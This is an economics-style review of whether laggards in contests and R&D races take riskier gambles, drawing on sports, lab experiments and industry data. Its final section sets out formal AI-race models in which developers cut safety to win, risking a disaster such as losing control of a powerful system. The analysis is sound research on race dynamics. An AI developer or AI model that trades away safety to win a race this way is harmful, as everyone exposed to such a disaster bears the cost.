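Lifters announced the lightest weights when they were in first place. The announced weights increased from first place to sixth and then fell, and below seventeenth place they were no different from the leader's. In sixth place, a lifter announced at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler estimate of this difference, which ignores the effect of earlier luck on rank, is 0.9 kg.

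The details fit a strategic explanation. In the simpler estimate, the two largest steps between neighbouring ranks were from first to second (0.40 kg) and from third to fourth (0.24 kg), where a lifter loses the lead or drops out of the medals. Lifters also announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was distant, and 1.2 kg less when the rival ahead was distant and the rival behind was close.

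Gambling is concentrated among contestants who are behind but still close enough to catch up, as in the models of long R&D races. Under the two-player formula, the contestant furthest behind would gamble the most. But a lifter in twentieth place has little to gain from gambling, because adding two kilograms is not enough for a medal and the nearby places all bring similar rewards.

However, announcing a heavier weight can raise a lifter's average result as well as its variance. Suppose a lifter who has already lifted 125 kg has a 40% chance of lifting 128 kg. If the average effect of weight applies, the chance at 130 kg is 37.6%. A failure leaves the 125 kg in place, so the heavier attempt raises the lifter's average gain from 1.2 kg to 1.9 kg and also widens the spread of results. A lifter with no successful attempt yet loses much more by failing, and the heavier attempt is worse on average.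 Some of the extra weight that laggards announce may therefore be a good bet on average, which leaders decline because they have a place to protect.

The study measured which weights lifters chose and whether they lifted them, but not whether heavier attempts won more medals. Adding 1.8 kg lowers a sixth-placed lifter's chance of success by about 2 percentage points. Yet at any given weight, lifters were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely reason is psychological pressure near the top, since lifters also did worse at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. A leader who expects to lift worse under pressure might choose a lighter weight for that reason, so some of the leaders' caution may not be strategic.

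### Football and a video game

A football coach who is losing can replace a defender with an attacker, which makes goals more likely for both teams. Grund and Gürtler examined such decisions in *An Empirical Study on Risk Taking in Tournaments* (2005) and, according to Genakos and Pagliero, found that losing teams were more likely to make a risky substitution.

But losing teams are also weaker on average, and weak teams might make different substitutions whatever the score. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, avoided this problem by studying football ties played over two games, in which chance decides which team plays at home first. That team is more likely to be ahead after the first game, and because the order is random, this advantage is unrelated to its ability.

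Theory suggests that the team behind after the first game should take more risk in the second because it has nothing to lose, and that the leading team should try harder because it is closer to the prize. A later paper, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments*, found support for neither prediction. Its design is stronger than a comparison of winning and losing teams, though the two effects work in opposite directions and might be hard to detect from results alone.

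Professional video games record every player's position, so researchers can see where a team chooses to compete. In *League of Legends*, two teams of five fight over a map where valuable monsters appear at known places, called pits. *Allocation Before the Clock* (2026) compares how many players each team sends to the pits when it is ahead or behind in gold, the game's currency.

Before a monster appears, most leading and trailing teams alike have nobody at the pit. Afterwards, the leading teams move in, while many trailing teams stay away. Forty-five seconds after the baron, a major monster, first appeared, trailing teams were 34.8 percentage points more likely than leading teams to have nobody at the pit. Fifteen seconds after a dragon reappeared, the difference was 33.7 points. Of 300 comparisons across monsters and times, 53 showed a reliable difference, and in all 53 the trailing teams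 held back more.

Staying away from the pit may be caution, since a fight there could change who is winning. It could also be a different kind of gamble. Gold buys better equipment, so the trailing team would probably lose the fight. It may do better to attack another part of the map while the leading team is busy, much as a trailing boat sails away from the boat in front. We can't tell which it is by counting the players who turn up.

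### A safe option and a risky one

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who is ahead and what each option pays. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had pairs of subjects choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy. In their model, the outcomes of the two players' risky strategies can be correlated to any degree, and the best choice depends heavily on this correlation and on the size of the lead.

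The formula for the spread of the final difference shows why. Suppose again that the leader is 10 points ahead, and that the safe option has a standard deviation of 5 and the risky option one of 20. If the laggard takes the risky option and the leader takes the safe one, the leader wins 68.6% of the time. The table shows what happens if the leader takes the risky option too.

| Correlation between the two risky outcomes | Leader's chance of winning if it also gambles |
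|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 0.9 | 86.8% |
| 1 | 100% |

The leader should let the laggard gamble alone when the outcomes are unrelated, but should copy the gamble when they are closely related, as in Cabral's example of the two laboratories.

The size of the lead matters if the risky option is also better on average. Suppose the risky option yields 4 more points on average, the contestants' outcomes are unrelated, and the laggard gambles. A leader who is 10 points ahead wins 61.4% of the time by playing safe and 63.8% by gambling, so it should gamble. With a 20-point lead, it wins 78.1% of the time by playing safe and 76.0% by gambling, so it should play safe.

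Nieken and Sliwka report that their subjects mostly behaved as the model predicts, which is evidence that people can take roughly the right amount of risk in a simple contest. This does not necessarily mean that only laggards gamble, because in some of these situations the leader's best choice is also to gamble.

Other experiments suggest that people follow the theory more readily when the recommended choice is cautious. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, designed a two-player contest in which both leaders and laggards should sometimes take a long shot. Players made the model's recommended choice 78% of the time. When that choice was the safe option, 95% of players made it, so most departures must have come when it was the long shot.

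Weaker contestants sometimes gamble more even when there is no running score. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a 2003 experimental study by Vandegrift and Brown on how ability and task difficulty affect risk-taking in tournaments. In at least some conditions, low-ability subjects were more likely to choose high-risk strategies.

### Too much risk

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a tournament in which taking any risk is a mistake. They divided 192 students at the University of Stavanger into groups of two or four, who played 15 rounds. Everyone began each round with 100 points and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. The student in each group with the most points at the end of the round won a cash prize (100 Norwegian kroner in the groups of four), and the others won nothing.

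Betting nothing is always the best choice. If the other three students all bet something, a student who bets nothing wins the round whenever all three lose their lotteries, which happens 51% of the time. A student who bets more than everyone else wins only by winning the lottery, which happens 20% of the time. If everyone bets nothing, a random draw picks the winner, so each student has a 25% chance.

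Most students bet anyway. In some groups of four, students also learned after each round how many points the winner had. A winning bet normally paid four times the stake, but in one version it paid ten times.

| Group | Average bet | Students betting zero in round 1 | Students betting zero in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 17.8 | 35% | 75% |
| Four students | 36.7 | 20% | 28% |
| Four students, told the winner's points | 50.5 | 7% | 34% |
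| Four students, told the winner's points, tenfold payout | 52.1 | 11% | 21% |

A bet loses a fifth of its value on average with the fourfold payout and doubles on average with the tenfold payout, yet students bet about the same under both. Eriksen and Kvaløy infer that the students were trying to win the tournament, not just collect points, and believed they had to take risks to win.

The best bet in this experiment is zero, which is also the lowest possible bet, so any mistake, even a careless one, counts as too much risk. But carelessness does not explain why students bet more when they had more rivals or heard about the winner. Among students with the fourfold payout who heard about the winner but never bet zero, the average bet rose from 67 points in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five. These students saw the totals of winning gamblers but much less of those who lost.

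Students who had just won a round tended to bet less in the next one, and frequent winners bet less in general. Each round started afresh, so nobody was behind, and this pattern is not evidence that losers gamble to catch up. Low bets also make winning more likely, so betting less may have led to the wins.

A student who was actually behind in this game would have a reason to gamble. If one student started with 99 points and three rivals with 100 bet nothing, a zero bet would lose for certain, while a bet of one point would win the round 20% of the time. Students would also have a reason to bet in a larger group. If all six members of a group bet nothing, each would win 17% of the time, so any one of them would do better by betting. The experiment shows that people can take far too much risk in a tournament, and that the risk can hurt them, but it does not test what they do when they fall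 behind.

In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss studied a related problem in which contestants decide when to stop a project that loses value on average. Contestants have a reason to continue because a lucky run could still win the prize, and the experiment found this kind of risk-taking. They can have this incentive without being behind, so a gamble with a poor average return does not by itself show that a contestant is trailing.

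### Too little risk

Contestants make the opposite mistake in a jeopardy race game, where two players take turns as they race to a goal. On each turn a player can "hold", which keeps the resources gained so far and passes the turn to the rival, or "roll", which may add to them but risks a temporary setback.

When a contestant is far enough behind, holding can be riskier than rolling again. Suppose each roll fails one time in six, the contestant needs four more successful rolls to finish, and the rival is certain to finish on its next turn. The contestant is certain to lose by holding but has a 48% chance of winning by continuing to roll.

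Seale, Stein and Rapoport (2014), in *Hold or roll*, worked out the equilibrium strategy and ran three experiments. Subjects held more often than they should have. The bias was much smaller when they had to commit in advance to how long they would keep taking the risk. Perhaps people grow reluctant to risk their gains as they watch them build up, and deciding beforehand avoids this.

Contestants in this game could take too much risk or too little, as they could in Lee and Wang's experiment, and in both cases they mainly took too little. The students in Eriksen and Kvaløy's experiment had no way to take too little risk. So these results do not really conflict, and a trailing contestant who needs a risky gamble may well fail to take it.

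Losing does not seem to create a general taste for risk either. *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2017) reports an experiment in which men who had lost a tournament became more risk-averse than men who had received the same low payment at random. The tournament was over, so the losers had no position to recover. Prospect theory might have predicted the opposite, at least if they felt their defeat as a loss. The result suggests that gambling during a contest is more likely to be a response to the chance of winning than to the feeling of being behind, though one experiment is weak evidence for that.

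### Laboratory patent races

Experiments on patent races mostly test how hard laggards work, not how much risk they take. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which two firms must complete several uncertain steps to win a patent. In the model, the leader invests more than the follower, and the race approaches a monopoly as the gap widens.

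Leaders invested no more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind, and a wider gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Tied competitors did invest more near the end, as the theory predicts, but subjects generally invested more as they progressed, so the theory may not explain the increase.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) got results closer to the theory, with followers investing the least. In each period, their subjects bought zero, one or two units of research, and two units cost more than three times as much as one. If both players invested, each gained an extra unit from the other's work. The first to reach a fixed target won the prize, and players who tied shared it. In equilibrium, a follower two or more units behind buys nothing, and the leader buys one unit per period.

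Progress in this race was certain, so a follower that far behind could not catch up by luck. Followers in Zizzo's experiment still had a chance of getting lucky, which may be why they kept investing. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made firms that were level invest more and firms that were behind invest less.

The followers' persistence in Zizzo's race shows that some laggards keep working when theory predicts they will ease off. The experiment did not test whether they would gamble, because the uncertainty was built into the research and nobody could choose a riskier method.

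### From contestants to organisations

In a World Economic Forum article (2017), Genakos compares athletes with a pharmaceutical firm that is behind in a patent race and starts to explore riskier projects. The comparison has some merit, because weightlifters are experienced professionals competing for large rewards, and the coach, rather than the lifter, usually decides how much risk to take by choosing the weight. Laboratory experiments can place people ahead or behind at random, which nobody can do with companies.

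But a coach does not have to persuade a board or raise money for the next attempt. Students in laboratory experiments play for small sums over an hour or so, and they don't risk losing their jobs or their company on a bad bet. The same limit applies to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants chose an unsafe option more often when they were behind. In an organisation, cautious managers and nervous lenders could block a gamble that a lone contestant would take, or an executive about to be fired could push one through.

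Contestants also know much more about their gambles than research directors do. A lifter has practised with almost the same weight, and Eriksen and Kvaløy told their students the exact odds. A research director often has to guess how far ahead the rival is, and may not know whether an untested method can work.

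## Do companies that are behind in R&D choose riskier projects?

Weightlifters announce each weight before they attempt it, so researchers can see how much risk they chose regardless of how the lift turns out. Companies rarely leave such a record. Economists who study R&D mostly have data on companies' spending, patents and product launches, which don't show how uncertain a project looked to the company that chose it.

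Researchers who only count innovations might conclude that a company has almost given up on R&D when it has actually switched to riskier projects. Suppose a reliable project has a 50% chance of improving a product by 10%, and a risky one has a 10% chance of improving it by 50%. Both improve it by 5% on average, but the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for the reliable project and 15 for the risky one. A company that switches from reliable projects to risky ones will innovate only a fifth as often.

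A good test would therefore measure each project's risk before anyone knew the outcome and include the projects that failed. It would also need to show that companies changed their choices because they had fallen behind, not because they were small, short of money or badly run.

### Who innovates more?

The best-known evidence comes from makers of computer disk drives. These companies competed on storage density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. According to the forum post *Is AI like disk drives*, the company with the highest density could take significant market share from its competitors. This made it unusually clear who was ahead.

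Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive companies behind the leader innovated more, after controlling for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker when companies made drives for their own computers or when there were many entrants. Rivalry between particular companies should matter less in those conditions, which suggests that the laggards were responding to their position. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies, from 1995 and 2004, in which companies that were behind also tried to catch up.

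But Lerner's result is better evidence that trailing firms try harder than that they choose riskier projects. It fits the work of the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which an established firm has less reason to innovate because a new product would take sales from its old one. If a leader earns 6 a year from its current drive and would earn 10 from a better one, developing the better drive gains it only 4, while a rival with no profitable drive would gain the full 10. The rival should therefore spend more on research even if neither firm can choose its level of risk.

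Established disk-drive manufacturers seem to have been strongly reluctant to displace their own products. Igami (2013) estimated a model of competition between manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 and found that this reluctance explained at least 51% of the delay between entrants' innovations and those of established firms. A laggard can also raise its drives' storage density by adopting components that the leader already uses, which is probably less risky than developing new ones.

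The lead in storage density changed hands often. The leaders in one year were less likely to innovate in the next than the companies just behind them, although companies far behind survived longer than expected in a winner-take-all race. Companies could overtake the leader without choosing riskier projects, because density grew roughly as if each company's percentage improvement were random. If two companies' densities differ by 10%, and each company's yearly growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the follower overtakes the leader in roughly a third of years, even if both use the same methods.

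Companies that are ahead do not always innovate less. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997 and found support for the model's prediction that leadership persists in mature generations of a product. *Technological leadership and innovation persistence* (Fontana and Moriniello, 2011), a preliminary conference paper, examined 1,818 local computer networking products that 265 companies launched between 1990 and 1999. It used prices to estimate the quality of each product's technical features, and classed companies close to the best available quality as leaders. Leaders innovated more persistently than laggards.

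We can't tell from Fontana and Moriniello's finding whether the laggards avoided risk, or from Lerner's whether they took it. A laggard that rarely launches a new product may have given up, or it may be working on risky projects that usually fail.

### Hits and misses among patents

Researchers can get a rough idea of the spread of a company's R&D results by counting how often later patents cite each of its patents. A company that takes more risks should produce more patents that are heavily cited and more that are never cited.

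In *Penalizing the Underdogs?*, Keum looked for this pattern among US listed companies between 1973 and 2000. Keum classed a company as a laggard in any year when its return on assets (profit as a share of what it owns) was below its industry's median. During this period, courts in many states enforced employers' implied promises of job security, which made it harder to dismiss employees. Keum expected these rulings to affect laggards most, since a company that wants to try something new may need to replace some staff.

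In states without such a ruling, companies filed about 3% more patents two years after falling below the median. The table shows the estimated increase by type of patent.

| Type of patent | Increase among laggards |
|---|---|
| All patents | 3.2% |
| The 5% most cited | 2.3% |
| The 10% most cited | 3.0% |
| Never cited | 2.6% |
| More novel half | 3.9% |
| Less novel half | 2.5% (not clearly different from zero) |

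Keum interprets the increase in both highly cited and uncited patents as a sign of riskier experimentation. But a company that files 3% more patents of its usual kind will also have about 3% more in each of these categories. Clear evidence of greater risk-taking would be a larger percentage increase at both extremes than in the middle, which the table does not show. This comparison is rough, however, because a logarithmic scale adjusted to include companies with no patents understates percentage changes in the rarer categories.

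The estimates for novelty are also inconclusive. Keum counts a patent as novel if it combines areas of technology that inventors in its field had rarely combined. Laggards' novel patents appear to have increased by 1.4 percentage points more than their conventional ones, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

Much of the increase seems to reflect extra spending. Laggards raised their R&D spending relative to their size, and when Keum accounts for the amount spent, the estimated increase in patents after three years falls from 3.5% to 1.7% and is no longer clearly different from zero. Many of the companies Keum counts as laggards may also have had only one unprofitable year, since 52% were back above the median the following year.

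The court rulings had a clearer effect. After a state adopted the rule, its laggards kept increasing their R&D spending but no longer obtained more patents. They also hired fewer new inventors and parted with fewer existing ones than laggards elsewhere. So a trailing company may want to change direction but be unable to make the staff changes this requires. Someone who looked only at its patents might mistake this for caution.

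Companies far behind responded less strongly to each further drop in profits. Keum estimates that, for the same drop in profits, patenting rose four to eight times as much among companies in the quarter just below the median as among those in the bottom quarter. Keum also reports that in Lerner's disk-drive data, companies in the bottom quarter were no more likely to increase innovation than those in the quarter above. Keum's explanation is that large reorganisations are disproportionately expensive. Fear of bankruptcy seems a less likely cause, because the pattern remained after Keum excluded the companies with the most debt.

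J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul found a similar pattern in *Motivation and Ability?* (2018), using a better measure of the risks companies take. According to NYU Stern's *Big Firms and Innovation*, they analysed patents granted between 1980 and 1997 and classed an invention as potentially radical if it drew on knowledge that inventors had rarely or never used for that purpose. They measured its eventual success separately, so a failed attempt could count as radical if it led to a patent.

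Established companies pursued radical inventions most when their performance was moderately below their goals, and less when it was far below or far above them. In *When Big Firms Are Most Likely to Innovate*, Eggers and Kaul suggest that a company just short of its goals hopes a big discovery will lift it above them. This fits the prediction that laggards gamble when the gap is moderate.

But a company may set its goals by its own past results, so it could miss them while still leading its industry. The finding would also fit prospect theory, with the company's goal as the reference point. Keum notes that models of technology races and theories based on goals make largely the same predictions, so we can't tell from this pattern which motive was at work.

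Eggers and Kaul also found that stronger companies were better at developing radical inventions, and concluded that companies moderately below their goals invest too much in them. In an interview for MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, Eggers said that diversified companies tended to pursue radical inventions most in the technology where they were struggling, but would have done better to build on their strengths in other technologies.

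These companies may have been right to gamble despite their low success rate, just as a losing football team can be right to throw a Hail Mary. To call the radical projects a mistake, we would need to know what the companies could have achieved with safer projects, and whether that would have been enough.

### Ambitious targets and volatile earnings

A company's R&D targets show what it was attempting before the results were known. In *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, Khanna and Iansiti (1997) collected data on these targets through fieldwork at every manufacturer of mainframes, the large computers organisations use for central records and transactions. Companies with larger market shares or more resources set more aggressive targets for the stages of their R&D projects.

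If aggressive targets are riskier, this finding is the opposite of what variance-seeking theory predicts. Khanna and Iansiti connect it with something that also discourages leaders from innovating, which is that their new products displace their own sales. A market leader gains little from a small improvement if the new computer mainly replaces its old one, so it may hold out for a large improvement. But a target describes the result a company hopes for, not the range of results it might get. A company with better engineers can set a harder target and still have the same chance of meeting it.

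Earnings volatility is a much less direct measure of project risk. *The Stock Market Valuation of R&D Leaders* (Lev, Radhakrishnan and Ciftci, 2006) compared R&D "leaders" and "followers" using US data from 1975 to 2002. Leaders' share prices were less volatile than those of followers that spent similar amounts on R&D. The paper is inconsistent about earnings. According to its introduction, R&D is associated with less volatile future earnings among leaders than among followers, but according to its abstract, the association is not lower among leaders.

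Neither version would show that trailing companies choose riskier projects. Lev and colleagues define a leader as a company that spends an above-average share of its sales or market value on R&D, whatever its position in the market. Their followers include makers of generic drugs, which copy medicines that already work. Such a company's earnings may vary widely from year to year even if it takes no risks in research.

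### New molecules and failed trials

Drug development offers better data. Companies usually patent a molecule before they test it in people, and US reporting requirements prevent them from running the later stages in secret. Researchers can therefore observe a project when it starts and follow it even if it fails.

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2020), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured each new drug candidate's novelty by how little of its chemical structure it shared with earlier candidates. The cholesterol drugs Mevacor and Zocor, for example, share 82% of their substructures. A candidate one standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win approval than other candidates for the same disease that entered development in the same quarter, which would lower a 10% chance of approval to 7.6%. But its patents were worth about 10% more, so novelty was risky but had a good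 average return.

Novel molecules made up 56% of large companies' projects and 47% of smaller companies'. To find out whether money explained the difference, Krieger and colleagues studied an expansion of US insurance cover for elderly people's prescriptions. Companies whose existing drugs for the elderly had longer left under patent stood to gain more from the expansion. They responded by developing more novel drugs, including drugs for children, whom the expansion did not cover, but they did not develop more close copies.

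The response was strongest among listed companies that had held little cash. Krieger and colleagues think that companies avoid novel drugs because a run of failures could force them to raise money from outside investors on poor terms. If a company loses income as it falls behind, this fear could make it more cautious, even though being behind gives it a reason to gamble.

However, wealthier companies aren't always ahead in R&D. A small company may have the most advanced treatment for a particular disease, while a large one trails in several. The results show that lack of money discourages risky research, but not how companies of equal wealth behave when one is ahead of the other.

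Drug failures late in testing give better evidence of how companies react to a setback, because their exact timing is close to random. This makes it easier to separate a company's reaction from its earlier plans. In *Rushed Innovation*, Hermosilla (2021) examined how large drug companies reacted when a drug failed in phase 3 trials, the largest and most expensive stage of testing, which a new drug usually has to pass before it can be sold.

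*Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), Hermosilla's summary of the research, covers about 400 failures at 20 companies between 2000 and 2015. In the year after a failure, the companies roughly doubled their licensing, which means buying the rights to develop other firms' drugs. A draft of the research, *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (2018), gives a smaller increase of almost 50% in the probability of licensing among companies that reacted. Drugs licensed within a year of a failure were about 10% less likely to reach the market than those licensed at other times.

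It isn't clear that these companies were seeking variance, though they look desperate. A gamble should offer a larger prize in return for a lower chance of success, and Hermosilla does not report that the rushed drugs were more valuable when they worked. More likely, the companies checked the drugs less carefully or negotiated worse contracts in their hurry, which is closer to cutting corners. The companies that reacted were also not necessarily behind. In the 2018 draft, larger companies with strong market positions to defend reacted more.

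*Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2026) reports higher success rates for licensed projects that were both high-risk and novel. This makes haste a more plausible explanation than licensing itself for the poor results after phase 3 failures.

Another sign to look for, based on Cabral's model, is whether laggards avoid the leader's method. But Conter and Ion (2025) found that development programmes across the drug industry increasingly pursue the same biological targets, so their approvals and failures have become more correlated. This could be because laggards copy leaders, leaders copy laggards, or everyone follows the same scientific news. Conter and Ion also found that companies increasingly cite lack of funding when they end a project, especially when raising money by selling shares is expensive. A laggard's risky project may therefore end before anyone learns whether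 it would have worked.

### The failures that disappear

Survivorship bias arises when researchers draw conclusions only from the companies that remain. Studies of gambles are especially prone to it, because a failed gamble can remove a company from the record.

Suppose that 100 trailing companies gamble and 100 play safe. Ten of the gamblers become industry leaders and the other 90 go bankrupt. Of the cautious companies, 60 survive in modest positions and 40 close. Someone who studies only the laggards that became leaders will find that all of them gambled, and may conclude that gambling is both normal and wise. Among all the survivors, only 10 out of 70, or 14%, gambled. The actual share among all the laggards was half, and those that gambled were much less likely to survive.

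Survivorship bias can make risky projects look more or less common than they were, depending on which survivors a researcher studies. The story of the perovskite superconductors is an example of a laggard reaching the top.

A researcher who visited only the surviving disk-drive makers in 1990 would have missed four-fifths of the industry's entrants. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) traced the companies that made rigid disk drives between 1975 and 1990. By 1990, all 17 of the companies active in 1976 had failed, left the industry or come under new ownership. Another 124 companies had entered, and 100 of them had also failed.

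Christensen and colleagues included companies that failed, which made their comparison of strategies fairer. Entrants that brought new, higher-performance components into established markets survived less often than those that used proven components to open new markets. At first sight, betting on new technology seems to have been the mistake.

Their paper also quotes success rates from Christensen's earlier, less rigorous analysis, which point to a different explanation. Companies that entered new markets succeeded 65% of the time with proven technology and 38% of the time with new technology. In established markets, the success rate was only 11%, whether the technology was new or proven. A company that had already chosen an established market might therefore have lost little by gambling on new technology, since proven technology rarely succeeded there either.

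Laggards that caught up may also have been unusually capable. In the model in *Essays in R&D competition*, a laggard overtakes the leader only if it is much better at research, while laggards that are slightly better fail and go unnoticed. Observers then see laggards win with dramatic inventions and may attribute this to their greater incentive to innovate, when it was due to their ability.

Patent studies partly share this problem. Uncited patents capture some disappointing projects, but research that produced nothing worth patenting doesn't appear in the data. If laggards' risky projects often end that way, the data used by Keum and by Eggers and Kaul would understate how much risk laggards took.

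### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates a switch to riskier methods after a company falls behind its rivals. Eggers and Kaul come closest because they separate an invention's novelty from its success, and they find most radical inventions among companies moderately below their goals. But missing a goal may not mean trailing a competitor, and their patent data leave out attempts that produced nothing. Drug data would include those attempts, but Krieger and colleagues used them to study the effects of wealth, and Hermosilla studied setbacks that often happened to companies in strong positions.

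The evidence that trailing companies try harder is better than the evidence that they choose riskier projects, though it varies between industries. But evidence about effort gives little support to either side of the argument about risk, because effort and risk can move in opposite directions.

Online prediction contests might make it easier to separate risk-taking from effort, because contestants work on the same problem, can often see their rank on a public leaderboard, and leave a record of their entries. Lemus and Marshall (2020) used such contests in *Dynamic Tournament Design* to study how leaderboards affect whether players quit or keep working, which is a question about effort. Researchers could use similar records to examine whether a contestant's scores become more erratic after a drop in rank. The rules would matter, however, because if only a contestant's best entry counts, a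 failed experiment doesn't lower the leader's score either, and both leaders and laggards can safely try wild ideas.

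## What do formal models of AI races predict for the laggard?

In the models described so far, a failed gamble hurts only the competitor that takes it. Formal models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that harms everyone, such as developers losing control of a powerful system.

A laggard that might cause such a disaster counts only the damage to itself, so it may accept a risk that would look terrible if it had to compensate everyone else. It also has to compare the disaster with the likely alternative, a rival's win. Researchers use the term "enmity" for how bad a rival's win would be for a competitor. Enmity is low for a company that would only lose some customers and high for a government that fears domination by a hostile state.

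### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) set out the model that later ones build on. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

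If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and the danger depends on its lead over the second team. Call that lead Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of building a successful AI. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ / e

The laggard never wins, but a close laggard makes the leader choose a lower safety level. The leader chooses the level at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. A lead of 0.4 reduces that to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 or more lets the leader be completely safe.

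If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks, because low safety hurts a team only if it wins, and a weak team rarely does. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while one with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. The more capable team still wins, so a weak team's risk-taking matters only if its rival is even weaker.

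In both cases, cutting safety raises a team's score by a known amount, and luck doesn't affect who finishes first. The model therefore covers corner-cutting, but teams in it can't gamble on a more variable score.

### When a shared disaster is worth risking

Suppose that winning is worth 1 to the laggard, a rival's win is worth −e and a disaster is worth −2. The laggard can wait, which is safe, or gamble, which causes a disaster 10% of the time. The table shows the laggard's expected payoffs. The chance of winning after a gamble is the chance if no disaster occurs.

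| Enmity (e) | Chance of winning if it waits | Chance of winning if it gambles | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 5% | 25% | −0.90 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | −1.00 | −1.06 |

A laggard that doesn't mind losing waits, because the gamble isn't worth the danger. A hostile laggard gambles on the same odds, but waits if it is so far behind that gambling would hardly help. In general, it gambles when

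(1 + e) × w > q × (2 − e)

where w is the increase in its overall chance of winning and q is the probability of disaster. In the first two rows, w is 17.5 percentage points, because the chance of winning rises from 5% to 90% of 25%.

Compared with losing, enmity (e) makes winning more valuable and a disaster less bad. With these odds, the laggard starts to gamble once e exceeds about 0.09, so "high" enmity need not mean hatred. If the disaster were worth −5 to the laggard, e would have to exceed about 1.2 before it gambled.

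The formula leaves out losses to everyone else. If nine other parties also lost 2 each in the disaster, they would together lose 1.8 on average from the gamble in the second row, while the laggard would gain 0.25.

### Waiting for a safer version

A laggard that waits may also learn how to make its technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this possibility in a model of two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level in each round. It can wait, deploy the most advanced version it knows how to build, or deploy a less advanced version that it understands better. The most advanced version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

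The winner receives 0 and the loser receives −e, where e is the enmity between the states. A disaster gives both states −1. Because e is always below 1, a disaster is worse than defeat even for bitter rivals.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In one numerical example, a version at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster 11% of the time, and a version one level below that limit causes one 1% of the time. The level 1 version is therefore eleven times as likely to cause a disaster when the laggard uses it as when the leader does.

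Suppose also that each deployment of the basic version has a 14% chance of ending the race, either in victory or disaster. The laggard then has a 3% chance of winning each time it deploys, and the leader has a 13% chance. The table shows the laggard's expected payoff if the leader keeps deploying the basic version, ignoring the small chance that either state moves up a level.

| Enmity | Laggard waits | Laggard deploys |
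|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.54 | −0.66 |
| 0.9 | −0.91 | −0.85 |

The laggard deploys if enmity is above about 0.77, even though each attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. Deploying raises the probability that the race ends in disaster from 7% to 43%. If the laggard reached level 2, it could deploy the same version as safely as the leader, and the probability of disaster would fall back to about 7%.

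A less capable laggard waits. If the basic version's chance of winning were 2 percentage points lower for both states, the laggard would narrowly prefer to wait even with an enmity of 0.9. Stafford and colleagues conclude more generally that a laggard uses the risky technology only when enmity is high and it is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning. Otherwise, it does not use the technology unless it catches up, so in those cases a close race is more dangerous.

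The laggard furthest behind does nothing, like a laggard past the drop-out boundary in Liu's model. Liu's laggard quits because it can no longer justify the running costs. In this model, waiting costs nothing, and the danger of disaster deters the laggard from acting.

Making the technology safer can bring the laggard back into the race. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most advanced version they can if it causes a disaster less than about 17% of the time. If the chance of disaster is slightly higher, the laggard may wait, which lowers the total risk. A safety improvement that cut the technology's chance of causing a disaster from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk.

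The main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so laggards can find the gamble attractive even when they bear all the damage. When the harm is shared, the leader has an extra reason to hurry, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster.

### What the laggard knows

Both of these models assume that a more capable team or a more advanced deployment has a clear advantage, but research is often less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the better performer now wins only with probability

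1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, each state has an even chance whatever it does. If m is very large, even a tiny lead is enough to win.

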